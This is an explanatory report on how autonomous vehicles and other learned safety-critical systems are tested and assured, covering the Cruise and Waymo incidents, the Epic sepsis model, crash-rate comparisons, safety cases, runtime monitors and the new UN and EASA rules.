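Tests that count collisions can easily miss this kind of failure. In a typical search for crashes, the simulation ends when the car hits someone, so engineers never see what it does next. To test that, they would need a simulator that continues past the impact and models a person under the car and what the sensors would still detect. They would also need a requirement for what the car should do when someone disappears from view after a collision. A simple one would be that the car stays still until a human has checked.

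Cruise's handling of the crash did further damage, because a regulator who can't rely on a company's account of a crash has little reason to rely on its simulation results. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because, as the department said and Cruise acknowledged, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the next morning. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

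### An update that made cars pass school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. Waymo's cars also had a rule to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. The software determined that some cars that had stopped for a school bus were blocking it, and those cars drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo gives this explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle regulator, to recall 3,067 vehicles.

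The rule about priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before. The danger arose only when the rule and the new prediction method worked together, so Waymo might have tested the new method separately and found it more accurate than the old one without seeing the danger.

Unlike a fatality rate, this failure rate was probably high enough to measure in simulation. Waymo says its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week. If they encountered 3,000 a week, the 12 traffic citations that it linked to the fault over about seven weeks would be one per 1,750 encounters. By the zero-failure bound, a little over 5,000 simulated encounters without a failure would have ruled out a rate that high. A thousand simulators can run that many one-minute tests in about five minutes. But the tests would have helped only if the simulated traffic had led the software to the same wrong conclusion. The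 recall report does not say whether Waymo had simulated stopped school buses before the August release.

Waymo installed a fix in all the cars between 5 and 17 November, after "successful validation", according to the recall report. The school-bus violations continued, and the Austin school district's count rose from 19 by the time of the recall to 23 by late January, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that Waymo met the district in December to review data on different light patterns and conditions. This suggests, but does not prove, that the earlier tests had not covered enough of those patterns and conditions.

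One later violation had a different cause, a remote assistant's mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were out, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A test of the software with a simulated assistant that always answers correctly would have missed this failure.

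Five human drivers passed the same bus. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Austin had recorded more than 10,000 violations by human drivers in a year, and that Waymo says it is confident its cars do better. That may be true, but we can't tell from these counts without knowing how many buses each group encountered.

On 9 November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. None of the violations in the recall report led to a collision.

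### Floods and a power cut

Some of Waymo's other failures involved unusual conditions. In May 2026, Waymo recalled software because its cars might slow for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The cars could detect the water, so the failure was at least partly in how they responded.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a weakness in Waymo's service as a whole. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's account to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), this worked without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise far above their usual volume. Cars waited longer for answers, and some stopped and blocked the road.

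The delay occurred because many cars requested help at once. Engineers could have simulated one car at one dark junction thousands of times without finding this problem, because a test would have had to include the whole fleet and its assistants.

### A sepsis alarm in hospitals

Medical software can also perform much worse in use than its developer reported. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was a fairly simple statistical formula rather than a deep neural network. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, which means the model ranked patients by risk fairly well.

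Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the results were as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

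The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was correct. Doctors had given antibiotics promptly in all but 183 of the cases it detected, so the alerts added little to what staff already knew.

A later Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues (2024) helps explain the difference. The model's AUC was 0.87 when the study included predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when the study included only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than guessing, with only those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have learned partly from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A high overall AUC was therefore the wrong requirement for an early warning. In 2022, Epic released a revised version and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it.

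### Fatal crashes replayed with a different driver

Waymo (2023) also cited simulations as evidence that its cars could reduce deaths and injuries. Before the cars had driven enough miles to compare serious crashes, the company reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of one of the drivers. Waymo reported that the system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

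The second figure is more informative because responding to someone else's mistake is a harder test. Many fatal crashes begin with a speeding or drunk driver, and a car that keeps to the speed limit avoids many of those just by driving normally.

The reconstructions cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they can show which of those the system would have avoided but not what new crashes it would cause. If it prevented all 100 crashes in a sample but caused 20 new ones elsewhere, the reconstructions would show a 100 percent reduction when the real reduction was 80 percent.

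Waymo makes a similar comparison for a real crash. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14, with more than five times the energy. The model compares braking in the same situation, so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have approached the school more slowly. The regulator is investigating how the cars behave in school zones.

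### The crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. The intervals below are calculated from Waymo's crash counts, with the human rates treated as exact.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
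|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers, using reports required by US law for its own crashes and police records for the human ones. It excludes freeways from both, and weights the human rates towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes. Waymo also counts vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles but one vehicle in a crash per 100 miles. A fleet's crash rate should be compared with the second figure.

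Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police and raises the human rate accordingly. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction 74 percent instead of 82. The 32 percent is a national estimate, and the true figure may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction in the other two rows, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse there.

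The human rate also has a large effect on comparisons between cities. Waymo's injury rate is 90 percent below the human rate in San Francisco (0.67 against 6.71) and 65 percent below it in Los Angeles (0.86 against 2.49). Most of the difference between the cities therefore comes from the human rate, and any error in that rate would directly affect these percentages.

Many of the analyses come from Waymo's own researchers, although several have appeared in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. Quartz (2026) reports that independent analysts note the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and the human drivers include people who are drunk or driving old cars. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo partly addresses the last point. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational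 Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report driverless crashes with the mix for human drivers, a check that does not depend on mileage. If one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than total crashes, its share shrinks. In Waymo's own figures, intersection collisions make up 39 percent of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but only 8 percent of Waymo's, while the share of rear-end collisions rises from 17 to 48 percent. The study found shifts in the same direction, so a mistake in counting miles is unlikely to explain the pattern.

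The reduction in injury crashes has also lasted. After Waymo's fleet had driven 7.1 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found that it had 85 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, or 80 percent fewer in the version published later. The fleet has since driven 38 times as far and expanded to more cities, and the reduction is now 82 percent. This is strong evidence that Waymo's service causes fewer injuries on the roads where it operates.

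### Deaths and single releases

Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they reduce deaths, and the company doesn't claim that they have. At the 2013 US average, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even if a fleet had only one, chance could easily explain the difference. Combining deaths with serious injuries doesn't solve the problem, because serious injuries are much more common and make up most of the total. The total could fall sharply with little or no fall in deaths.

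Safety on freeways is also unsettled, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. The safety of individual software versions is unsettled too, because the record combines them all. The favourable total includes the weeks in which the cars were illegally passing school buses, but those violations don't affect it because they caused no collisions.

### Which cases become public

The failures described here are unusually well documented. The NTSB released more than 400 pages on the Tempe crash, and Cruise commissioned reports of 109 and 86 pages. No developer publishes comparable detail about the faults its engineers found in simulation and fixed before release, so a few famous crashes can't show how often testing fails.

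It is fairer to judge a missing test by whether a systematic method would have led engineers to it than by how obvious it looks in hindsight. Before the Cruise crash, engineers deciding what to simulate had to choose the case of a person trapped under the car from countless others that seemed equally unlikely. They could have reached it by asking what the car should do after each kind of collision.

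Even detailed reports have limits. Cruise's technical report is redacted, and the law firm that wrote the main report also had Cruise and General Motors as clients, as Smith (2024) points out. Luu compared the main report with five news stories about it and suspected that four of the writers had not read it.

Selection also affects the favourable record, because Cruise halted its service after its crash while Waymo continued and accumulated miles. Waymo's results are good evidence about Waymo, but they don't show how another company's cars will perform after a similar amount of simulation.

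### Comparing predictions with results

None of these records shows whether simulated failure rates predict real ones. To find out, a developer would have to state, before a release, how many crashes of each kind it expects per million miles, with a margin of error, and then publish the actual numbers for that release.

Suppose a developer's simulations predict 0.3 airbag crashes per million miles, and the new version drives 50 million miles. If the prediction is correct, the developer should expect 15 crashes, and the count would usually fall between 8 and 23. If the true rate were twice the prediction, the count would exceed 23 nearly nine times out of ten. Fifty million miles are therefore enough to detect a large error in the simulated rate of airbag crashes. For serious injuries at Waymo's current rate, the developer would expect only about half a crash over the same distance, too few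 to reveal much about the simulation's accuracy.

Hard braking and near misses are much more common than crashes, so a simulator's predictions of them could be checked sooner. But a simulator that predicts near misses well may still be wrong about crashes, because a crash may depend on a rare sensor fault that has no effect on ordinary near misses.

For each real failure, developers could also publish whether their tests had produced the same kind of failure before release. If the tests had, the fault lay in how the company responded to the result. If not, engineers could rerun the scene in the simulator. If the failure then appears, the original test scenarios didn't cover it. If it still doesn't appear, the simulator is probably at fault.

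Companies release only the versions that pass, so the comparison could reveal simulations that are too optimistic but still could not show how many rejected versions would have been safe.

Waymo comes closest to publishing the data needed to compare simulation's predictions with real crashes. It says its crash record validates, after the fact, the process it uses to judge when cars are ready for release, and it makes its crash and mileage data public. But its safety data page gives no crash rates predicted by simulation. The record supports the process as a whole, and simulation's share of the result can't be separated out because the process also includes limits on where the cars drive and help from remote staff.

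## How do safety cases and regulators combine the evidence?

Each method described so far leaves a gap that engineers must fill with other kinds of evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by the combined evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UN's new rules for automated vehicles require manufacturers to supply one.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A simulation report, a track-test log and some heatmaps supply only the evidence for a safety case. The safety case must also state what this evidence is supposed to establish (the claim) and why it does so (the argument).

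Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes. The main claim, or goal, goes at the top. A strategy splits it into smaller goals until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly. Boxes at the side hold the assumptions and the context, such as "dry motorways in daylight". If the operator starts sending trucks out in snow, the argument no longer holds, even though the test results have not changed.

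### A case for one manoeuvre

Suppose a company wants to show that its self-driving truck responds safely when another vehicle cuts into its lane on a dry motorway in daylight. The main claim is that the truck causes a collision in fewer than 1 in 10,000 avoidable cut-ins. A cut-in is avoidable if the truck could prevent a collision by braking at 5 metres per second squared, starting half a second after the other vehicle crosses the lane marking.

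| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The planner brakes hard enough if it receives correct positions and speeds | A map of braking force over its five inputs, with a limit on how much the force can change between tested points | The brakes deliver the force that the planner requests |
| The camera network reports the other vehicle in time | 3,000 independent cut-ins recorded on the road, none reported late | Future cut-ins resemble the recorded ones |
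| The network does not need to see brake lights | Heatmaps highlighted the lights, but the network still detected the vehicles after engineers edited them out | The edited pictures resemble real vehicles with broken lights |
| The software avoids collisions in simulation | 30,000 random cut-ins, all with at least 2 metres to spare | The scenario catalogue contains the dangerous cut-ins in realistic proportions |
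| The simulator is never wrong by more than 2 metres | 300 matched cut-ins on a test track, all within 2 metres | Cut-ins on the track resemble those on motorways |

The explanation has a small part in this case. It led engineers to a possible weakness, and the edited pictures supplied the evidence.

Setting out the argument shows that the simulator is its weakest point. By the zero-failure bound, 30,000 simulated cut-ins without a failure are enough to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. But 300 matched tests can only show that large simulator errors occur in no more than about 1 in 100 cut-ins. The company could run 30,000 track tests, or use measurements of the brakes and tyres to argue that a 2-metre error is much less likely than 1 in 100. Otherwise it has to make a weaker claim.

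A reviewer should also ask how the main claim could be false even if all the smaller ones were true. For example, the truck's computer may be slower than the one in the laboratory, so the planner receives correct positions too late. The company then needs to add a claim about timing, with its own evidence.

### Adding up the doubts

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the simulation results are misleading and a 5 percent chance that the road recordings are. If either kind of evidence would be enough on its own to show that the truck is safe, the assessor's conclusion is wrong only if both are misleading. If the two doubts are independent, the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent.

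But the doubts about the two kinds of evidence may have the same source. If the company chose both its simulated scenes and its recordings from one catalogue of cut-ins that leaves out motorcycles squeezing between lanes, both kinds of evidence are misleading, and in the worst case the second removes none of the doubt left by the first.

The calculation is different if the conclusion depends on both pieces of evidence being right. In the truck example, the simulated cut-ins are weak evidence unless the simulator is accurate, so doubt about either the cut-in results or the simulator's accuracy reduces confidence in the conclusion.

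| How the conclusion depends on the two pieces of evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|
| Either is enough, and the doubts are independent | 0.25% |
| Either is enough, but the catalogue accounts for 4 of each 5 percentage points | About 4% |
| Either is enough, but the catalogue accounts for all the doubt | 5% |
| Both are necessary, and the doubts are independent | 9.75% |
| Both are necessary, and the doubts never coincide | 10% |

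The more claims a safety argument depends on, the stronger the support each one needs. If a conclusion requires five claims to be true and the assessor has a 5 percent doubt about each, the doubt about the conclusion could be as high as 25 percent.

The company could make the doubts more independent by having a second team build its own catalogue from police crash reports. The assessor would still need a reason to believe that the two teams don't overlook the same things, since even Knight and Leveson's separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs.

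### AMLAS

Paterson and colleagues developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for building the safety case of a learned component while engineers are developing it. It has six stages, shown here for the truck's camera network:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers establish what the truck needs from the network. A missed vehicle may cause a crash, while a vehicle reported in the wrong lane may make the truck brake for nothing.
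2. **Requirements.** They turn "detect a vehicle that cuts in" into something measurable, such as a position within half a metre in 9 of the first 10 frames, and argue that this is enough to keep the truck safe.
3. **Data.** They specify what the training and test pictures must include, such as motorcycles, trailers and low sun.
4. **Learning.** They justify their choice of network and training method.
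5. **Verification.** They test the trained network on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. **Deployment.** They check that the network still meets the truck's safety requirements when it runs on the truck's own cameras and computer.

AMLAS provides a template argument for each stage, with blanks for the system's details. Engineers often have to return to an earlier stage. For example, if verification shows that the network misses motorcycles in low sun, they may revise the requirement and collect more pictures. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous, and a completed template can look convincing even if its reasoning is wrong for that system.

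The second stage is probably the hardest for perception. A network could meet the "9 of 10 frames" requirement on average and still miss one kind of vehicle in every frame, which is the same problem as Pai's missed signs. AMLAS requires engineers to argue that the requirement is sufficient, but it can't supply the argument. The method is mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in use, so it does not directly cover a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

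Paterson and colleagues report uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. These uses show that engineers can apply the method, but not that the resulting systems have fewer accidents.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

Engineers can also reduce how much they have to show about a network by adding a runtime monitor, a program that checks the system while it operates. If the monitor detects danger, it hands control to a fallback controller, which is usually much simpler than the network.

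Suppose the truck's monitor uses only radar and one rule about distance. The truck is closing on another vehicle at 10 metres per second, and the fallback controller takes half a second to apply the brakes, which uses up 5 metres. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 10 metres, so the monitor must act while the gap is at least 15 metres. If it acts at 12 metres, it identifies the danger correctly, but the truck still hits the other vehicle at about 5.5 metres per second.

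If the network makes a dangerous mistake in 1 in 1,000 cut-ins, and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those mistakes, the truck fails in 1 in a million cut-ins. Engineers need about 3,000 failure-free tests to support the network's figure, compared with about 3 million to support the truck's figure by testing the whole truck.

The monitor's figure is hard to support because it has to hold for the cut-ins in which the network fails. Engineers would need to see the monitor catch about 3,000 network failures without missing one. In random testing, the network fails once in 1,000 cut-ins, so collecting 3,000 failures would take 3 million cut-ins and save no testing.

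Engineers can instead replace the network's output with "road clear" in 3,000 random cut-ins and check that the monitor intervenes every time. This test assumes that the monitor works as well in conditions that actually cause the network to miss a vehicle. Heavy snow could affect both the camera and the radar, so engineers have to test such shared causes of failure separately.

A short rule about distance also suits conventional verification because engineers can write an exact requirement for it, trace the requirement to the code, and test every condition. This advantage disappears if the monitor is a neural network, such as one that detects unfamiliar pictures.

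Monitors also raise false alarms. If a truck drives 100,000 miles a year and its monitor brakes hard for no reason once every 1,000 miles, the drivers behind it face 100 emergency stops a year. Making the monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but leaves less time to respond to real danger.

Finally, the fallback has to be safe wherever it takes over. The Cruise taxi's plan to pull over was dangerous because a woman was under the car. A fallback can also fail at its own task, as the F-16's ground-avoidance system did in Delecki and colleagues' simulations. Under the University of York's guidance on whole autonomous systems, engineers should define a minimum-risk strategy for conditions the system wasn't designed for and demonstrate that the system follows it.

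### An outside review

Someone other than the manufacturer should check a safety case, because the people who wrote it may not notice what they left out. Edge Case, a safety engineering firm, spent three months reviewing the case for Aurora's self-driving trucks. Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case* reports that the reviewers examined the case's overall structure and a representative sample of the evidence. They compared the documents with US government guidance and industry standards, including UL 4600, which covers safety cases for autonomous products. They concluded that the case was well structured, in line with good practice and kept up to date.

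These conclusions describe the quality of the argument and are not a measured crash rate. Reviewing a sample can also miss faulty evidence. If reviewers check 60 randomly chosen items and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of all items are faulty. In a case with 1,000 items, nearly 50 could still be faulty, and one may be enough to invalidate the argument.

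Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Aurora says he had no part in selecting the project or in the findings. Even so, the reviewer was not fully independent, and the published conclusions come from the two companies. The review would be stronger evidence if the companies also published the reviewers' objections and Aurora's changes in response.

### The new vehicle rules

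In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules with the same requirements but different legal effects. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement on type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before the manufacturer sells it. According to The Korea Herald, a vehicle approved in one of the agreement's countries can go on sale in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and has no mutual recognition of approvals.

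UN Regulation No. 185 takes effect on the day the objection period ends, around 30 January 2027, unless at least 13 of the 62 parties object. The official United Nations notice supports this date, and a UN official told AFP that he expected the rules to start in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected sooner, in about a month.

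Global Technical Regulation No. 26 needed only the vote to become an official UN regulation, but it doesn't bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of it into national law, and must give reasons if it finds it can't. UNECE's meeting records show that China had already based more detailed national rules on the draft.

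The main requirements, besides credible test environments, are:

- **A safety management system.** Manufacturers need audited procedures for managing safety over the system's whole life, such as a rule about who can stop a release.
- **A safety case.** Manufacturers must demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk.
- **Monitoring in service.** They must track how the vehicles perform on the road and report it.
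- **Data storage.** Vehicles must record safety-relevant data, which investigators can use to reconstruct a crash.

The draft global regulation on automated driving systems set no single performance figure that every vehicle has to meet, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the standard is instead a "competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or distracted. For example, a careful driver would not have passed the school buses that Waymo's cars passed.

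A flexible standard leaves a lot to assessors' judgment. In September 2026, according to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 lack assessment instructions, and some assessment instructions have no matching requirement. Two approval authorities could therefore reach different decisions on the same safety case, even though other countries would have to accept either decision.

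Japan has asked whether the rules need changes for end-to-end systems, in which one neural network does everything from perception to driving decisions. They might, because the safety argument in the truck example has separate claims for the camera network and the planner, and an end-to-end system doesn't separate the two. The manufacturer of such a system would have to rely more on tests of the whole vehicle, or on a separate monitor.

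Another UK paper suggests requirements for what a vehicle should do when expected remote help doesn't arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut. The working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The US regulator is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases.

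Manufacturers can also use ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024 and which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It builds on two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a short circuit in the brake controller. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that can't see through fog. ISO/PAS 8800 applies both standards to learned components and sets requirements for data and for a safety argument. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less agreement among its members.

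### Aviation proposals

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, is still developing its rules for machine learning. In November 2025 it responded to the EU's AI Act with NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation. In June 2026 it published a proposed third issue of its Concept Paper, which develops the guidance further.

EASA's guidance centres on learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the data and the training process. Applicants must show that their data represent the conditions of use, and that the network performs well on new inputs and remains stable when inputs change slightly. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that introducing AI must not lower safety expectations. It wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. EASA sorts uses into levels, from Level 1, where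 the system assists a human, to Level 3, where it operates with little or no human intervention.

The same principle applies to AI tools that engineers use. A tool needs formal qualification if engineers rely on its output without an independent check, but it may not if someone independently checks all of that output. A learned simulator would therefore need qualification if nobody compared its scenes with real ones.

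The contents list in the 2024 issue of EASA's Concept Paper separates explanations for developers and accident investigators from explanations for pilots and controllers, who need them while they are working. The distinction is useful because the evidence that explanations help is much weaker for pilots and controllers. EASA also says that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the human's role has to be realistic in abnormal conditions.

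Aircraft manufacturers do not yet have an established equivalent of DO-178C for neural networks. The aviation standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint group to write one, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EASA described the standard as still in progress in March 2024 and did not list it among its current guidance in its September 2026 overview.

### Monitoring after approval

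The vehicle rules allow a system to go on sale while some doubts remain. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that this makes the public subjects of an experiment. He examines Regulation 2022/1426, the first European framework for type approval of automated driving, and finds that road tests and monitoring after sale have removed the boundary between testing a vehicle and deploying it. In his view, type approval never resolves the uncertainty, and regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology while the vehicles are on the road.

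The European Union argues in the regulation's introduction that automated driving systems are too complex for tests alone to be enough, so manufacturers must also document that their systems are free of unreasonable risk throughout their lifetime. Statistics also support monitoring. No company can drive 275 million miles without a death before it sells its first car, so a regulator who required that evidence would in effect ban the technology, including cars that would save lives.

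Eriksson is right that the uncertainty moves onto public roads, and the regulators are right that they can't remove it beforehand. His argument applies equally to the UN rules, which also depend on monitoring. The remaining dispute is over how many people get hurt before monitoring reveals a dangerous system.

Suppose human drivers cause 0.2 serious injuries per million miles, and a new driving system causes twice as many. Over 50 million miles, a regulator would expect 10 serious injuries from human drivers and 20 from the system. If the regulator stops any system that causes 16 or more over that distance, it has about an 84 percent chance of stopping this one, and a 5 percent chance of wrongly stopping one that is as safe as human drivers. A smaller fleet takes longer to drive those miles, but about the same number of people are injured before the regulator has enough evidence.

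Regulators can act sooner if they count events that happen before anyone is hurt. Waymo's school-bus fault was discovered through traffic violations, without a collision. The European Commission has proposed indicators such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. In a data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, this distance separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883. That result makes the distance a promising warning sign, but does not show that a system with fewer close approaches will have fewer serious crashes.

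Frequent software updates make monitoring harder. Three thousand cars that each drive 150 miles a day need nearly four months to cover 50 million miles. If the manufacturer updates the software every month, the data will come from four different versions. The Netherlands has proposed that regulators audit how a manufacturer manages its AI, partly to avoid repeating the approval for every model update. This would let manufacturers fix faults quickly, but a bad update could also reach the road without a new approval.
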